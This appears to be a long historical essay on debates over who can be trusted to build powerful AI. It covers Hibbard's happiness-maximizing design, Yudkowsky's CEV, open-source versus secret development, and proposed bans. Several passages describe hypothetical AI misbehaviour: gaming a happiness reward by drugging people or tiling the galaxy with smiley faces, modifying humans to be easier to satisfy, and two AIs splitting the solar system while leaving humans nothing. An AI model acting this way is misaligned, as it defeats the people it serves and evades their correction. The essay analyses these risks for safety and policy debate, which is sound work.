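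In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected to regulation partly because "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a social process. It fails as soon as someone else makes the same demand. The same objection applies to a small group that plans to build an AI whose actions will affect everybody. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (May 2006), Hibbard asked whether the Institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react, and if not, how it would enforce its design except through government.

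### Whether "human happiness" was a safe value

The most damaging objection to the draft was that it might require companies to build a dangerous AI. Hibbard had first proposed the happiness value in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), where he rejected Asimov's laws of robotics because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought people would welcome a regulation requiring machines to love all humans, as they welcome safety rules for cars and household chemicals. Because a machine told to maximize average happiness might let unhappy people die, he wanted it to value each person as a mother values each of her children.

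Yudkowsky found a loophole within hours of reading the draft. An AI could satisfy the rule by giving everyone a drug that made them blissful, or by replacing people with quintillions of tiny mannequins that looked happy. It would appear to work until it was powerful enough to do this. Hibbard wanted the law to require this kind of AI, but Yudkowsky said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design as "invariably fatal".

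Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that an intelligent mind would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice made him happy, but that it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. However, he cared about his wife as well as the sound. An AI rewarded for the sound alone might accept the recording as a substitute.

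The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter that used the 2001 article as an example of technical failure. He asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction because Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

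On 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) answered in *Two draft papers* that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way somebody wants. He imagined training an AI on 15 examples: three human smiles, marked as good, and 12 dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. The rule "approve of smiling humans" fits all 15, but so does "approve of anything shaped like a smile". The AI then encounters 18 new things, including two human smiles and three tiny smiley faces. It would approve of two of them if it had learned the first rule and five if it had learned the second. An AI that had learned the second rule could still distinguish a smiley face from a person, but nothing in its training would have made that difference affect its approval.

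Yudkowsky argued that more intelligence would not help, because the AI would still lack information about what its programmers wanted. The programmers would not get a chance to supply it later, either. In an earlier message, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that a young AI could not yet fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody would have a reason to correct it for wanting to. Once it could, a vast number of tiny smiles would outweigh the programmers' frowns for the AI.

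By then, Hibbard had changed his design. On 7 June, Hibbard (2006) rejected the fixed, built-in happiness detector that his draft regulation had seemed to require. He now wanted the AI to keep learning what happiness was by seeking people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought this had the same flaw, since tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. On 15 June, Hibbard (2006) replied that people broadly agree about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do.

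Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had not proved that every AI trained by reinforcement must fail, and had only given examples of failure using algorithms Hibbard had never proposed. The complaint was fair in an argument between researchers. But Hibbard's own regulation required designers to convince inspectors that a design was safe, and he had not yet specified an algorithm to inspect.

In September 2012, Hibbard acknowledged a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). He wrote that his AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but he now considered it moot because he had replaced the old design. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, his paper presenting the new design, won a Singularity Institute prize for the best work on AI safety at a conference that year, as he records in *The Reductionist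 Apocalypse*. He then became a research associate of the institute, which he had criticised for years.

If Congress had passed the draft regulation in 2003, inspectors could have enforced it perfectly and still approved an AI that its author later thought would alter people to make them easier to please. They could have used the same chip locks, certificates and embedded teams to enforce a better standard, but neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky had one.

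## The case for a design that does not depend on its builders' character

From 2001, Yudkowsky was also looking for a design that would give an AI the same values no matter which competent team built it. Two engineers who disagree about everything can still make calculators that give the same answers. He hoped that two teams with different morals could likewise build AIs that reached the same moral conclusions. Outsiders would then have less reason to care about the builders' character.

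### Leitl's objections

Leitl attacked the idea on the Extropians list in June 2002. He liked AI "just fine", but he did not want one to improve itself out of control while people could only watch. He expected a very small group to write down what it saw as the moral consensus of the day, build that into a seed AI, and enforce it through a "despot proxy". Yudkowsky called this a misrepresentation. He said the AI didn't have to be recognisably the Institute's, and that nobody could tell from it that a programmer had enjoyed Terry Pratchett's novels.

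On 9 June, Leitl answered, "If you make it, it's most assuredly yours." Yudkowsky replied the same day that helping to cause an AI to exist is different from putting a personal stamp on it, because any other sufficiently competent group might have produced exactly the same AI.

Leitl also thought humans were too limited to make decisions on this scale, and he trusted nobody's judgement about them. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was why a Friendly AI had to be "more than a proxy for the programmers". Leitl said his point was that he did not trust Yudkowsky, or anybody else "who goes on two legs", to build a runaway AI of any kind. Yudkowsky wrote, "Okay, turn the problem over to a Friendly AI," but people would still have to build that AI.

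Leitl objected mainly to enforcement in Yudkowsky's "Sysop Scenario", in which a superintelligence acts as a kind of operating system for all the matter in the solar system. An AI that controlled the hardware on which everyone lived could block anything it disapproved of, and Leitl thought such absolute control was "intrinsically evil" whatever the rules were. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil too. He saw no moral difference between threatening a gunman with life in prison and making the gun fail, except that the second works better and frightens people less. He agreed that altering people's plans inside their heads would be "entirely evil". He also said that the scenario was separate from Friendly AI and that he should never have brought it up.

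The comparison with physics is not very convincing, because somebody would have to write the Sysop's rules, unlike the law of gravity. Yudkowsky pointed out that perfect enforcement would make a law against slavery work better. Perfect enforcement would also have made it impossible to hide escaped slaves when the law supported their owners.

Leitl feared that an AI enforcing a fixed consensus would stop morality from changing. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would instead study its programmers' moral judgements, work out the process that had produced them, and adopt that process without anything peculiar to those programmers, who were only "sample instances of humans". If Leitl was saner than Yudkowsky, the AI would have no special reason to listen to Yudkowsky. He expected a Friendly AI to read their argument one day and side with whichever of them was thinking clearly, if either was.

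Neither persuaded the other. Leitl complained that Yudkowsky kept sending people to an "unreadable" document of more than 800 kilobytes, and admitted he didn't know the details of the design. Yudkowsky said he had already answered the questions. A few days later Leitl wrote that he would "use plastique, not words" if he thought such efforts had a chance. He worried more that the ideas would inspire somebody more capable.

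### Learning from programmers without copying them

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used "shaper" for anything that produces or changes a person's moral beliefs. Suppose somebody proposes that an AI give half as much weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P. Most people would reject the proposal and, if asked why, would say that everyone counts equally. Their belief in equality is a shaper, and so is their deeper expectation that an exception needs a reason.

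An AI that knew the shapers could correct its programmers. If a programmer told it that something was moral, it might find that she had combined a sound principle with a false belief about the facts. It would keep the principle, correct the belief, and draw the conclusion she should have drawn.

Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. An AI that copied its programmer's verdict would inherit her politics. If it learned the wish to reduce accidents instead, it could look at the accident figures. Two AIs taught by opposing parties would then choose the same side, which shows how such a design could remove the programmers' influence.

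Moral disagreements that do not depend on facts are harder. Yudkowsky thought of a person as having three layers: the mental machinery that all healthy humans share, the abilities and strengths of emotion that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and ideas. He wanted the AI's values to rest on the first two layers, with nothing from the original programmer's third. He expected that when the AI combined the wishes of all humanity, selfish wishes would largely cancel out and wishes for fairness would add up.

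Suppose 1,000 people are dividing a cake, and each gives half a vote to taking the whole cake for themselves and half a vote to equal shares. Equal shares get 500 votes, and each of the 1,000 selfish plans gets half a vote. Equal shares win because each person's selfish vote goes to a different plan. But if 800 of the people shared a prejudice against the other 200, their votes for it would add up just as the votes for fairness do.

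Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be able to doubt its programmers. Their assurance that they are reliable is poor evidence, both for the AI and for outsiders, because unreliable programmers might say the same. If a mature AI read about human nature and decided there was at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers had vastly overstated their confidence in everything, its confidence in their statements would never exceed 99.8%, however often they repeated them.

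He thought that two AIs taught by different people would "quite probably" turn out identical if both teachers wanted the AI to be independent of them. He called his conclusions very tentative, and nobody had built such an AI to test them.

### Extrapolating everyone

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave a fuller account of what the AI should try to work out. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky said Fred's "volition" is for box B, since he would have chosen it if he had known. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

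Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up together for longer. It would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky named three things that would weaken a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable the wish is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.

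Yudkowsky's proposal considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gave no formula for measuring strength, so the programmers would have to choose one. He wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and to stop safely if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict. When he published the document, he already doubted that all of these rules belonged in the first version.

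That version was only meant to find out what humanity wanted to run, which might be a different AI, a legislature or nothing at all. In June 2004, Yudkowsky explained on SL4 that the AI should treat its own decisions as an estimate of what an extrapolated humankind would decide. If it were instead a servant trying to satisfy people's wishes, he said, it might alter people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard found the same fault in his own 2001 design eight years after Yudkowsky's post.

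### Why the programmers should not choose

Yudkowsky called the programmers of a Friendly AI "ordinary shmucks" who did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. To show that this was more than modesty, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves how they would advise an atheistic American Jew who was building one. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that could save someone from errors he doesn't know he is making. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him not to trust his present self, and to include the whole world because he would never agree to include only Islam. They would then have to follow the same advice themselves.

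He also thought programmers would get morality wrong. People have hundreds of drives, so a list of ten commandments would leave out most of what they care about, and he expected at least three of any ten inalienable rights he wrote down to be mistaken. If an AI was going to enforce its builders' values, everybody else would also have a reason to fight over who built it.

Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the proposal, was uncomfortable with how much power it gave the majority. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to include a bill of rights, because he thought that would amount to taking over the world. This is a serious defect for anyone who thinks slavery is wrong whatever the majority wants. The only protection he offered was that somebody might be able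 to stop the AI before it acted.

### The Last Judge

That person would be the Last Judge, whom the programmers would choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and either approve or reject it, but could not ask for changes.

Yudkowsky was unsure whether a Last Judge was a good idea. He thought that if they had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage and might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake. A Last Judge might veto a good future for similar reasons. He left the question of whether one was necessary to a future theory of Friendly AI. Either way, he did not want anyone to set the AI irrevocably in motion until it was significantly better than its programmers at checking that a Friendly AI worked.

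Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers could abandon the AI, but they could not adjust it until they liked the result. However, if they can veto one version and try another, they gain some control over the result. Choosing among three versions gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, which Yudkowsky was willing to allow. Choosing among 16 gives them 4 bits, and he thought a team should be extremely reluctant to go that far. To judge how much influence a team had, an outsider would therefore need to know how many versions it had discarded.

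The judge is also a weak check on dishonest builders, who would choose the judge and could ignore the answer. The AI itself would supply the prediction, and it might supply a false one if its goals were bad.

### Whether several AIs could check one another

On 30 May 2004 Yudkowsky answered a proposal from Mark Waser, another SL4 member, for a different kind of check. Waser thought relying on a single AI was a really bad idea, so he imagined four Friendly AIs in close contact. One makes what looks like an improvement to its goals, but in unexpected circumstances the change turns out to be catastrophic for humanity. The other three have not made the change, so they outvote the first AI and it undoes the damage.

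Yudkowsky replied with a letter he had written to Drexler a year earlier. In it, he imagined a society that sends urgent messages by several runners, because any one of them might collapse. Each runner has many parts and stops if any part fails. If two runners could merge, each part would have a spare, and the merged runner would stop only if both copies of the same part failed. He thought people trust groups more than individuals because humans cannot merge, and that this habit misleads them about AIs.

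The table gives the chance that a message arrives if each part has an invented 10% chance of failing, independently of the others.

| Messengers | 3 parts each | 30 parts each |
|---|---|---|
| One runner | 73% | 4% |
| Two separate runners | 93% | 8% |
| Two merged runners | 97% | 74% |
| Twelve separate runners | over 99.9% | 41% |

The merged pair beats two separate runners in both cases, and with 30 parts it also beats twelve. But the calculation assumes that failures are independent. If both copies of a part have the same flaw, the spare is useless. Waser's three AIs helped because they had not made the change that the first one had. They would have helped just as much if they had been differing parts of one AI, but identical copies would not have helped.

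Yudkowsky also described two AIs, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. They might agree to split the solar system and leave humans with nothing. This is a good argument against expecting a crowd of indifferent AIs to be fair to people. It doesn't apply to Waser's AIs, which all cared about people but might still make mistakes.

He ended by saying that he was too busy to explain all his reasons, that fresh advice to a specialist in his own field fails at least 95% of the time, and that if he said he had already thought of something, he had. He was asking Waser to trust him, even though his design was supposed to make its builders' character unimportant.

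### Hibbard's critique

Hibbard reviewed the proposal in December 2005 and found it better than the Institute's earlier guidelines. He thought the extrapolation was nothing special, because any intelligent system predicts the future to pursue its values. Apart from the extrapolation, CEV looked to him much like his own plan to maximize long-term human happiness, except that he wanted the AI and humanity to keep interacting instead of having the AI compute a "final" answer in advance. Yudkowsky's proposal partly meets this objection, because it lets humanity replace the first version and describes any life under CEV as a breathing space.

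Hibbard also doubted that humanity's wishes would converge, since a prediction covers a range of possible futures and perhaps no single volition would fit them all. Yudkowsky expected some agreement because people who hate each other cancel out, while people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who love everyone, add up. If there was no agreement, he wanted the AI to shut down. Hibbard asked how a shutdown would stop anybody else from building a superintelligence by other means. He named Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government as competitors with far more money than the Institute.

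Yudkowsky gives no good answer to that in his document. He advises readers to ignore politics because he still thought accidents by well-meaning researchers were the more likely danger. But a project that shuts itself down does nothing to prevent those accidents elsewhere.

Hibbard also noticed that Yudkowsky mocked AIs that would mistake tiny smiley faces for happy people, yet assumed that his own AI would know when humanity was screaming. Yudkowsky could reply that his AI would model people's minds instead of responding to their faces. But its programmers would still have to define what counts as a person and as that person's wish, and a mistake in either definition could be as disastrous as a mistake about smiles.

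Hibbard also complained that the proposal did not specify what values would guide the AI while it was still developing. Human brains learn through reward and punishment, and he suspected that intelligence might be impossible in practice without them. Yudkowsky had expected programmers to work on the early version for years, but he left the technical side out of the document.

### What outsiders would still have to trust

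Yudkowsky conceded that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He would start with the billions of people now alive and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so chimpanzees would have no say in whether they counted. He would combine everyone's wishes instead of giving each person a separate sphere, because a collective system could later vote to become an individual one, but an individual system could not become collective. He accepted the risk that committed libertarians might lose their only chance of freedom. He hoped that different reasonable starting points would lead to the same result but did not know whether they would.

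Even if they did, a builder who wanted to rule the world would not use the design. It could protect the public from the prejudices of builders who had already decided to give up control, but that decision depends on their character. The design also requires more competence from them, because they would have to define a person's volition correctly as well as make the AI work.

Builders who meant to keep control could also claim to be running CEV. To check this, outsiders would need to see the code, understand it, and confirm that it was the code on the machine. They might also ask two rival teams to build the system separately and compare the two systems' predictions before switching either one on. Different predictions would show that at least one team's choices or mistakes had affected the result, though matching predictions would not rule out a shared mistake. Nobody could have run that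 test in 2004, because Yudkowsky had described what he wanted but did not yet know how to build it.

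## Two further answers: open the code, or let nobody build it

Publishing a program's source code lets anyone examine its design. In late 2010, commenters on LessWrong argued over whether the Singularity Institute should do this. One had received private assurances that the Institute would make significant efforts "not to do nasty things", and thought sincere private assurances were the best anyone could hope for. Another replied that such assurances were "usually worth diddly-squat" compared with open-source code, and that publishing code was how programmers traditionally showed they wouldn't take the results for themselves.

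A third commenter explained that Yudkowsky's own writing couldn't settle the matter, because someone who secretly wanted to shape the future to his own liking would also write articles about working for the benefit of humanity. Publishing code is a better signal because a dishonest builder has more to lose from it, since rivals can use whatever the builder gives away.

### The four conditions

The main critic of openness in the thread thought it would be disastrous because anyone who can inspect the code for errors can also run it. Instead of one team deciding whether the safety measures were good enough, many teams would each decide for themselves. Some might change the AI's goals to suit themselves, and the hastiest team would win. The critic preferred to let trustworthy people study the code in a controlled place and leave without a copy. Even that seemed risky to the critic, because revealing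 that the AI existed would attract spies and attackers.

The supporter of open source answered that sharing code would make it harder for any one group to get far ahead, which would help defend against a disreputable organisation seeking a lasting lead.

The critic replied that this defence would work only if four conditions all held, and guessed a probability for each.

| Condition | Critic's probability | Chance of all four if this one were certain |
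|---|---|---|
| No AI ever improves itself explosively | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| Everyone has to share code, so no bad group can add secret improvements | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Competing AIs stay in a stable balance of power throughout | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable | 0.5 | 0.004 |

If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500. They probably aren't independent, because a balance of power is easier to keep if no AI improves explosively. But the chance that all four hold can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so on these guesses it is at most one in 20.

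The supporter disagreed with most of this and singled out the second condition. The critic's 0.2 implied a probability of 0.8 that some bad group would keep its improvements secret, which the supporter thought was far too low. If the supporter is right, the condition is even less likely to hold. If its probability were 0.05, the product would fall to 0.0005. The supporter's case therefore depends on denying that openness needs every group to share. The supporter thought that some groups would keep secrets whatever anyone else did, but that open code would at least leave everybody else less far behind them.

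That complaint is fair, because the arithmetic gives odds for openness but none for secrecy. A one in 500 chance is terrible if a careful team working in private has an even chance of success, but openness might be the better choice if the private team's chance is one in 5,000. To compare them, the critic would have had to estimate how likely the team was to be both good and competent, which the two sides had disagreed about from the start.

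The supporter also argued that if the makers of an open program behave unethically, somebody can copy the code and start an ethical version. The critic answered that a copy gives people good software but doesn't stop anyone else from running an unethical AI. The supporter pointed to the developers of the office software LibreOffice, who had just made such a copy because they feared what Oracle would do with the original. The supporter also thought that people with a good AI of their own could anticipate attacks and build defences.

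### Secret projects and their members

Goertzel, whose AI project OpenCog was open source, and his colleague Joel Pitt favored openness in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), though they admitted that this preference was an intuition and that there were good arguments against it. They distrusted any self-appointed elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They warned that outsiders could force their way into such a group, a member could defect for money or power, or somebody could subvert its leaders. They did not take seriously any group's confidence that it was immune to these risks.

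Advocates of open code also thought closed projects got less useful criticism, because outside theorists can't find flaws in a design they haven't seen. Programmers have a similar saying, Linus's law, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

Terrorists might copy an open AI project and make something terrible from it. Goertzel and Pitt pointed out that textbooks and the internet already described many dangerous technologies, and that terrorist groups made little use of them. The people who join such groups usually can't turn published research into a working machine. This is reassuring if the design still needs expert engineering, but less so if anyone can download and run the finished program. It also doesn't address the danger from careless experts, whom the LessWrong critic feared more.

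### OpenAI's promise

In December 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory whose purpose included openness. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview with the journalist Steven Levy in which Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone instead of belonging to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, but "it will just be open source".

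*Should AI Be Open?*, a Slate Star Codex blog post, made much the same objection as the LessWrong critic. It gave the example of a Dr. Good, who takes precautions, a Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother, and a Dr. Evil. If all three have the same research, Dr. Amoral and Dr. Evil can get ahead while Dr. Good takes precautions.

Hibbard answered in March 2016, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*: "But how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" He had argued earlier that open-source design would reassure the public that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decisions. Now he wanted people to be so outraged by large secret AI projects that the best developers would refuse to join them. His model was the anger of Volkswagen owners, whose cars contained software that did something different from what the company claimed. Trade secrecy had helped hide the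 deception, but the researchers who exposed it didn't need the code. They drove the cars on ordinary roads and measured the exhaust. Outsiders can therefore sometimes catch a dishonest developer by testing a product whose design is secret.

OpenAI's founders were less committed to openness than the interview suggested. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email exchange about the Slate Star Codex post that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and he thought OpenAI did not have to share the science. He still considered sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. The public learned of this only in March 2024, when OpenAI published the emails in response to Musk's lawsuit.

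So for eight years, outsiders had a promise of openness that the people who made it had already discussed ending. Anyone can examine the code a developer has published, but outsiders have to take the developer's word that it will publish the next version.

OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for most of 2019, saying that people might misuse it. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design or training data, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell which mattered more. In an interview with The Verge, quoted in *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI*, Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He thought open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become unbelievably potent.

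The blog's writer started from the same premise but concluded that nothing so powerful should belong to a profit-seeking company. Sutskever's argument is a good reason to keep a dangerous program away from most people, but it doesn't show that the company that made the program should be the one to keep it.

Yudkowsky had always sided with the critic in this dispute. In an online question session in September 2021, he called OpenAI's founding idea close to the worst strategy possible. He thought researchers used up a little more of the world's remaining time with each step from keeping a result quiet to demonstrating it, publishing a paper, releasing the code and finally releasing the model. He wanted laboratories to promote people who published nothing, and he wanted to work on unpublished projects with a few people whom he or someone else had vetted. This secrecy would slow careless rivals,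 but outsiders would have only the vetters' word to rely on.

### What published weights reveal

When the developers of today's large models publish anything, they usually publish the weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. By late 2026, the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the strongest closed ones.

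Outsiders who have a model's weights can run it as often as they like, without the developer watching or filtering the answers. They can study its internal workings, retrain it to see what changes, and confirm that two people have tested the same file. The developer can't quietly replace a copy they have already downloaded. Researchers who use a closed model over the internet depend on the company for all of this.

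Linus's law doesn't apply well to model weights, though, because nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. A hidden flaw may show up only in response to an input that no tester thinks of. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on an Open Source Initiative forum, argues that nobody can be confident in a model without inspecting its training data. It observes that businesses use open-weight models from Meta and the French company Mistral because those makers have a reputation, face regulation and have many other users. These customers are still partly trusting the builder. Weights also don't show whether the developer has a stronger unreleased model, or whether its online service runs the published version.

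The old objection to openness has become stronger now that developers publish finished models. Aguirre (2025), in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, warned that releasing an AI with human-level abilities effectively removes any guardrails, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to ignore them. Aguirre noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised in early 2024 to build such an AI and open-source it, and that people at the Chinese company DeepSeek had announced a similar plan. By July 2025, Zuckerberg was saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

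Releasing weights also takes away an inspector's power to stop a system that fails. If an inspector finds a fault in a closed model, the company can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of computers. The newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* makes this point about a bill that critics accused of killing open source, even though it put expensive requirements on closed laboratories and no restrictions on open models. Its writer replied that no law can both prevent catastrophes and let anyone post any model they like on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

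*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes a compromise in which developers tell the public what their latest systems can do, let outside scientists study those systems and criticise the argument that they are safe, and keep the weights away from terrorists. This is close to the controlled reading room that the LessWrong critic had in mind in 2010. Publishing safety measures and goals lets outsiders criticise them without giving rivals the means to catch up.

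The compromise still leaves one group in control of the AI. The compromise's author had once thought the best protection against bad people was for good people to build the AI first, but came to believe that even good people would be tempted to abuse that much power.

### Letting nobody build it

If nobody can be trusted with such an AI, and giving it to everyone is worse, the remaining choice is not to build it. Leitl had said this on the Extropians list. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had proposed in the magazine *Wired* giving up research into technologies that were too dangerous, including intelligent robots. Neither had much influence on the people trying to build AI.

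In 2021, Yudkowsky still thought a halt was hopeless. At the September question session he said he had written fiction about a world that made all its powerful computers in a single hidden base, but that Earth "was never going to go down that route". When somebody asked about stirring up public fear of AI research, he answered that it might cause a delay of three months or two years, and asked what the delay would be for "if we all die at the end". He expected officials to respond to the fear with a government project, which would be harder to improve than DeepMind.

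In March 2023, Yudkowsky changed his public recommendation, calling in a *Time* essay for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an air strike. In 2000, he had argued against Leitl's threat to use nuclear weapons on AI facilities.

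He argued that AI's abilities had advanced far beyond anyone's understanding of how the systems worked inside. Getting from the first work on AI to the models of 2023 had taken about 60 years, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. In January 2024 MIRI said its own kind of safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and made public persuasion and policy its priorities.

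Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the full argument in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting its weights until it performs well, and then find out how it behaves, rather than designing its thoughts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce goals that nobody chose, and they expect the first serious failure to kill everyone. They therefore think that even a company with the best intentions would fail.

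In 2003 Yudkowsky hoped that the leading project would contain people bright enough to solve the problem. Twenty years later he no longer believed any of them were close, so a ban would put much less at risk. He had also doubted that officials could judge an AI by its design, but enforcing a general halt doesn't require that. The book proposes a very low limit. Nobody could have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. It would also outlaw publishing research that makes AI training more efficient, because better methods would let a small cluster do the work of a large one.

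The book also answers Yudkowsky's earlier question about what a delay would be for. It suggests using the time to make people more intelligent, perhaps intelligent enough to solve the problem.

MIRI drafted a treaty in November 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban some kinds of research. Its drafters assumed the countries would not trust one another, so much of the text covers how to track chips and verify their use. Hibbard had wanted locks in chips for a similar purpose, but he would have licensed safe projects, while MIRI's draft would halt them all.

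Others had also begun to call for a prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, published a statement against developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and in November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

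### The case against a ban

In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt set out much of the practical case against a ban. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik moment" that would convince the public and politicians that human-level AI was near. Before that moment, they thought, no government would restrict software that made money and improved people's lives, and afterwards the benefits would be too obvious for a ban. Some countries would press ahead while diplomats were still negotiating, and the rest would see themselves losing an advantage. They saw hope for a treaty only if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, giving diplomats time to catch up.

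They also doubted that a legislator could say what to ban. They asked at what level of intelligence a government would outlaw a search engine, a call-center chatbot or a cleaning robot. A dozen experts had recently held a workshop to devise tests of progress towards general AI and had reached no firm conclusion. The Sanders and Casar bill has met the same difficulty. The magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the bill's ban would criminalise AI that people already use. A limit on computing power, like Hibbard's, avoids having to define intelligence but can miss an efficient program.

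Goertzel and Pitt thought secret AI work would be much harder to discover than nuclear tests. That was reasonable when a small team with ordinary computers might have built a general AI, but it is less convincing for models that need enormous data centers full of specialised chips. Open weights, however, create a gap in enforcement that they did not consider. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticizes well-known forecasts for treating open models as if they will disappear, although all the evidence suggests that global enforcement against them would be neither quick nor easy. Even if a halt began tomorrow, every open model already released would stay in circulation, and anyone could improve it with whatever chips they had.

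Their most serious objection was that a failed ban could be worse than none, because careful countries would stop and "rogue nations" would carry on. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard the same thing in 2003. Whether this objection is decisive depends on how dangerous the world would be without a ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 50% with no ban, 10% with a ban that works and 80% with one that fails. The ban is worth trying only if its chance of working is above 43%. If the risk is instead 95% with no ban and 100% with a failed one, and a working ban still reduces it to 10%, a chance of about 6% is enough. A person who came to see AI as more dangerous could therefore go from opposing a ban to demanding one without becoming more hopeful that governments could make it work.

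The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think the danger is much smaller, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that attempts to keep AI in a few hands are hard to enforce and make society more fragile, since a single failure then matters more. They favoured defences that work no matter who has the AI. A ban would also delay AI's benefits. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, acknowledged this problem in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, recorded on openparliament.ca. He wanted models that could help discover drugs, but asked whether people also wanted models that might help someone make an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon, and whether those should be open source.

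Many people who oppose a ban would rather their own country won the race. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, considers what the winner would do next. If the United States builds human-level AI a year or two before China and then does nothing more, China catches up, and the world has two such AIs instead of one. To keep its lead, the winner would have to stop its rivals, and would then be enforcing a ban on everyone except itself. The rivals would have to trust the winner's intentions and competence, with even less chance to check them than under a treaty.

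## The assumptions about AI on which the two sides parted

In 2003 Hibbard and Yudkowsky expected very different things of AI, and much of their disagreement over whom to trust followed from that. A lead of a year or two in building AI gives the leader lasting power only if AI improves so quickly that rivals can't catch up. On 10 May Yudkowsky told Hibbard that Hibbard's political recommendations seemed to come from "an extremely different model of AI". He listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making and rejected all of them. Hibbard went through the list the next day.

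| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals | Objected only to "short-term", because an intelligent machine considers long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same methods | Mostly accepted it, but added that efficient algorithms matter too |
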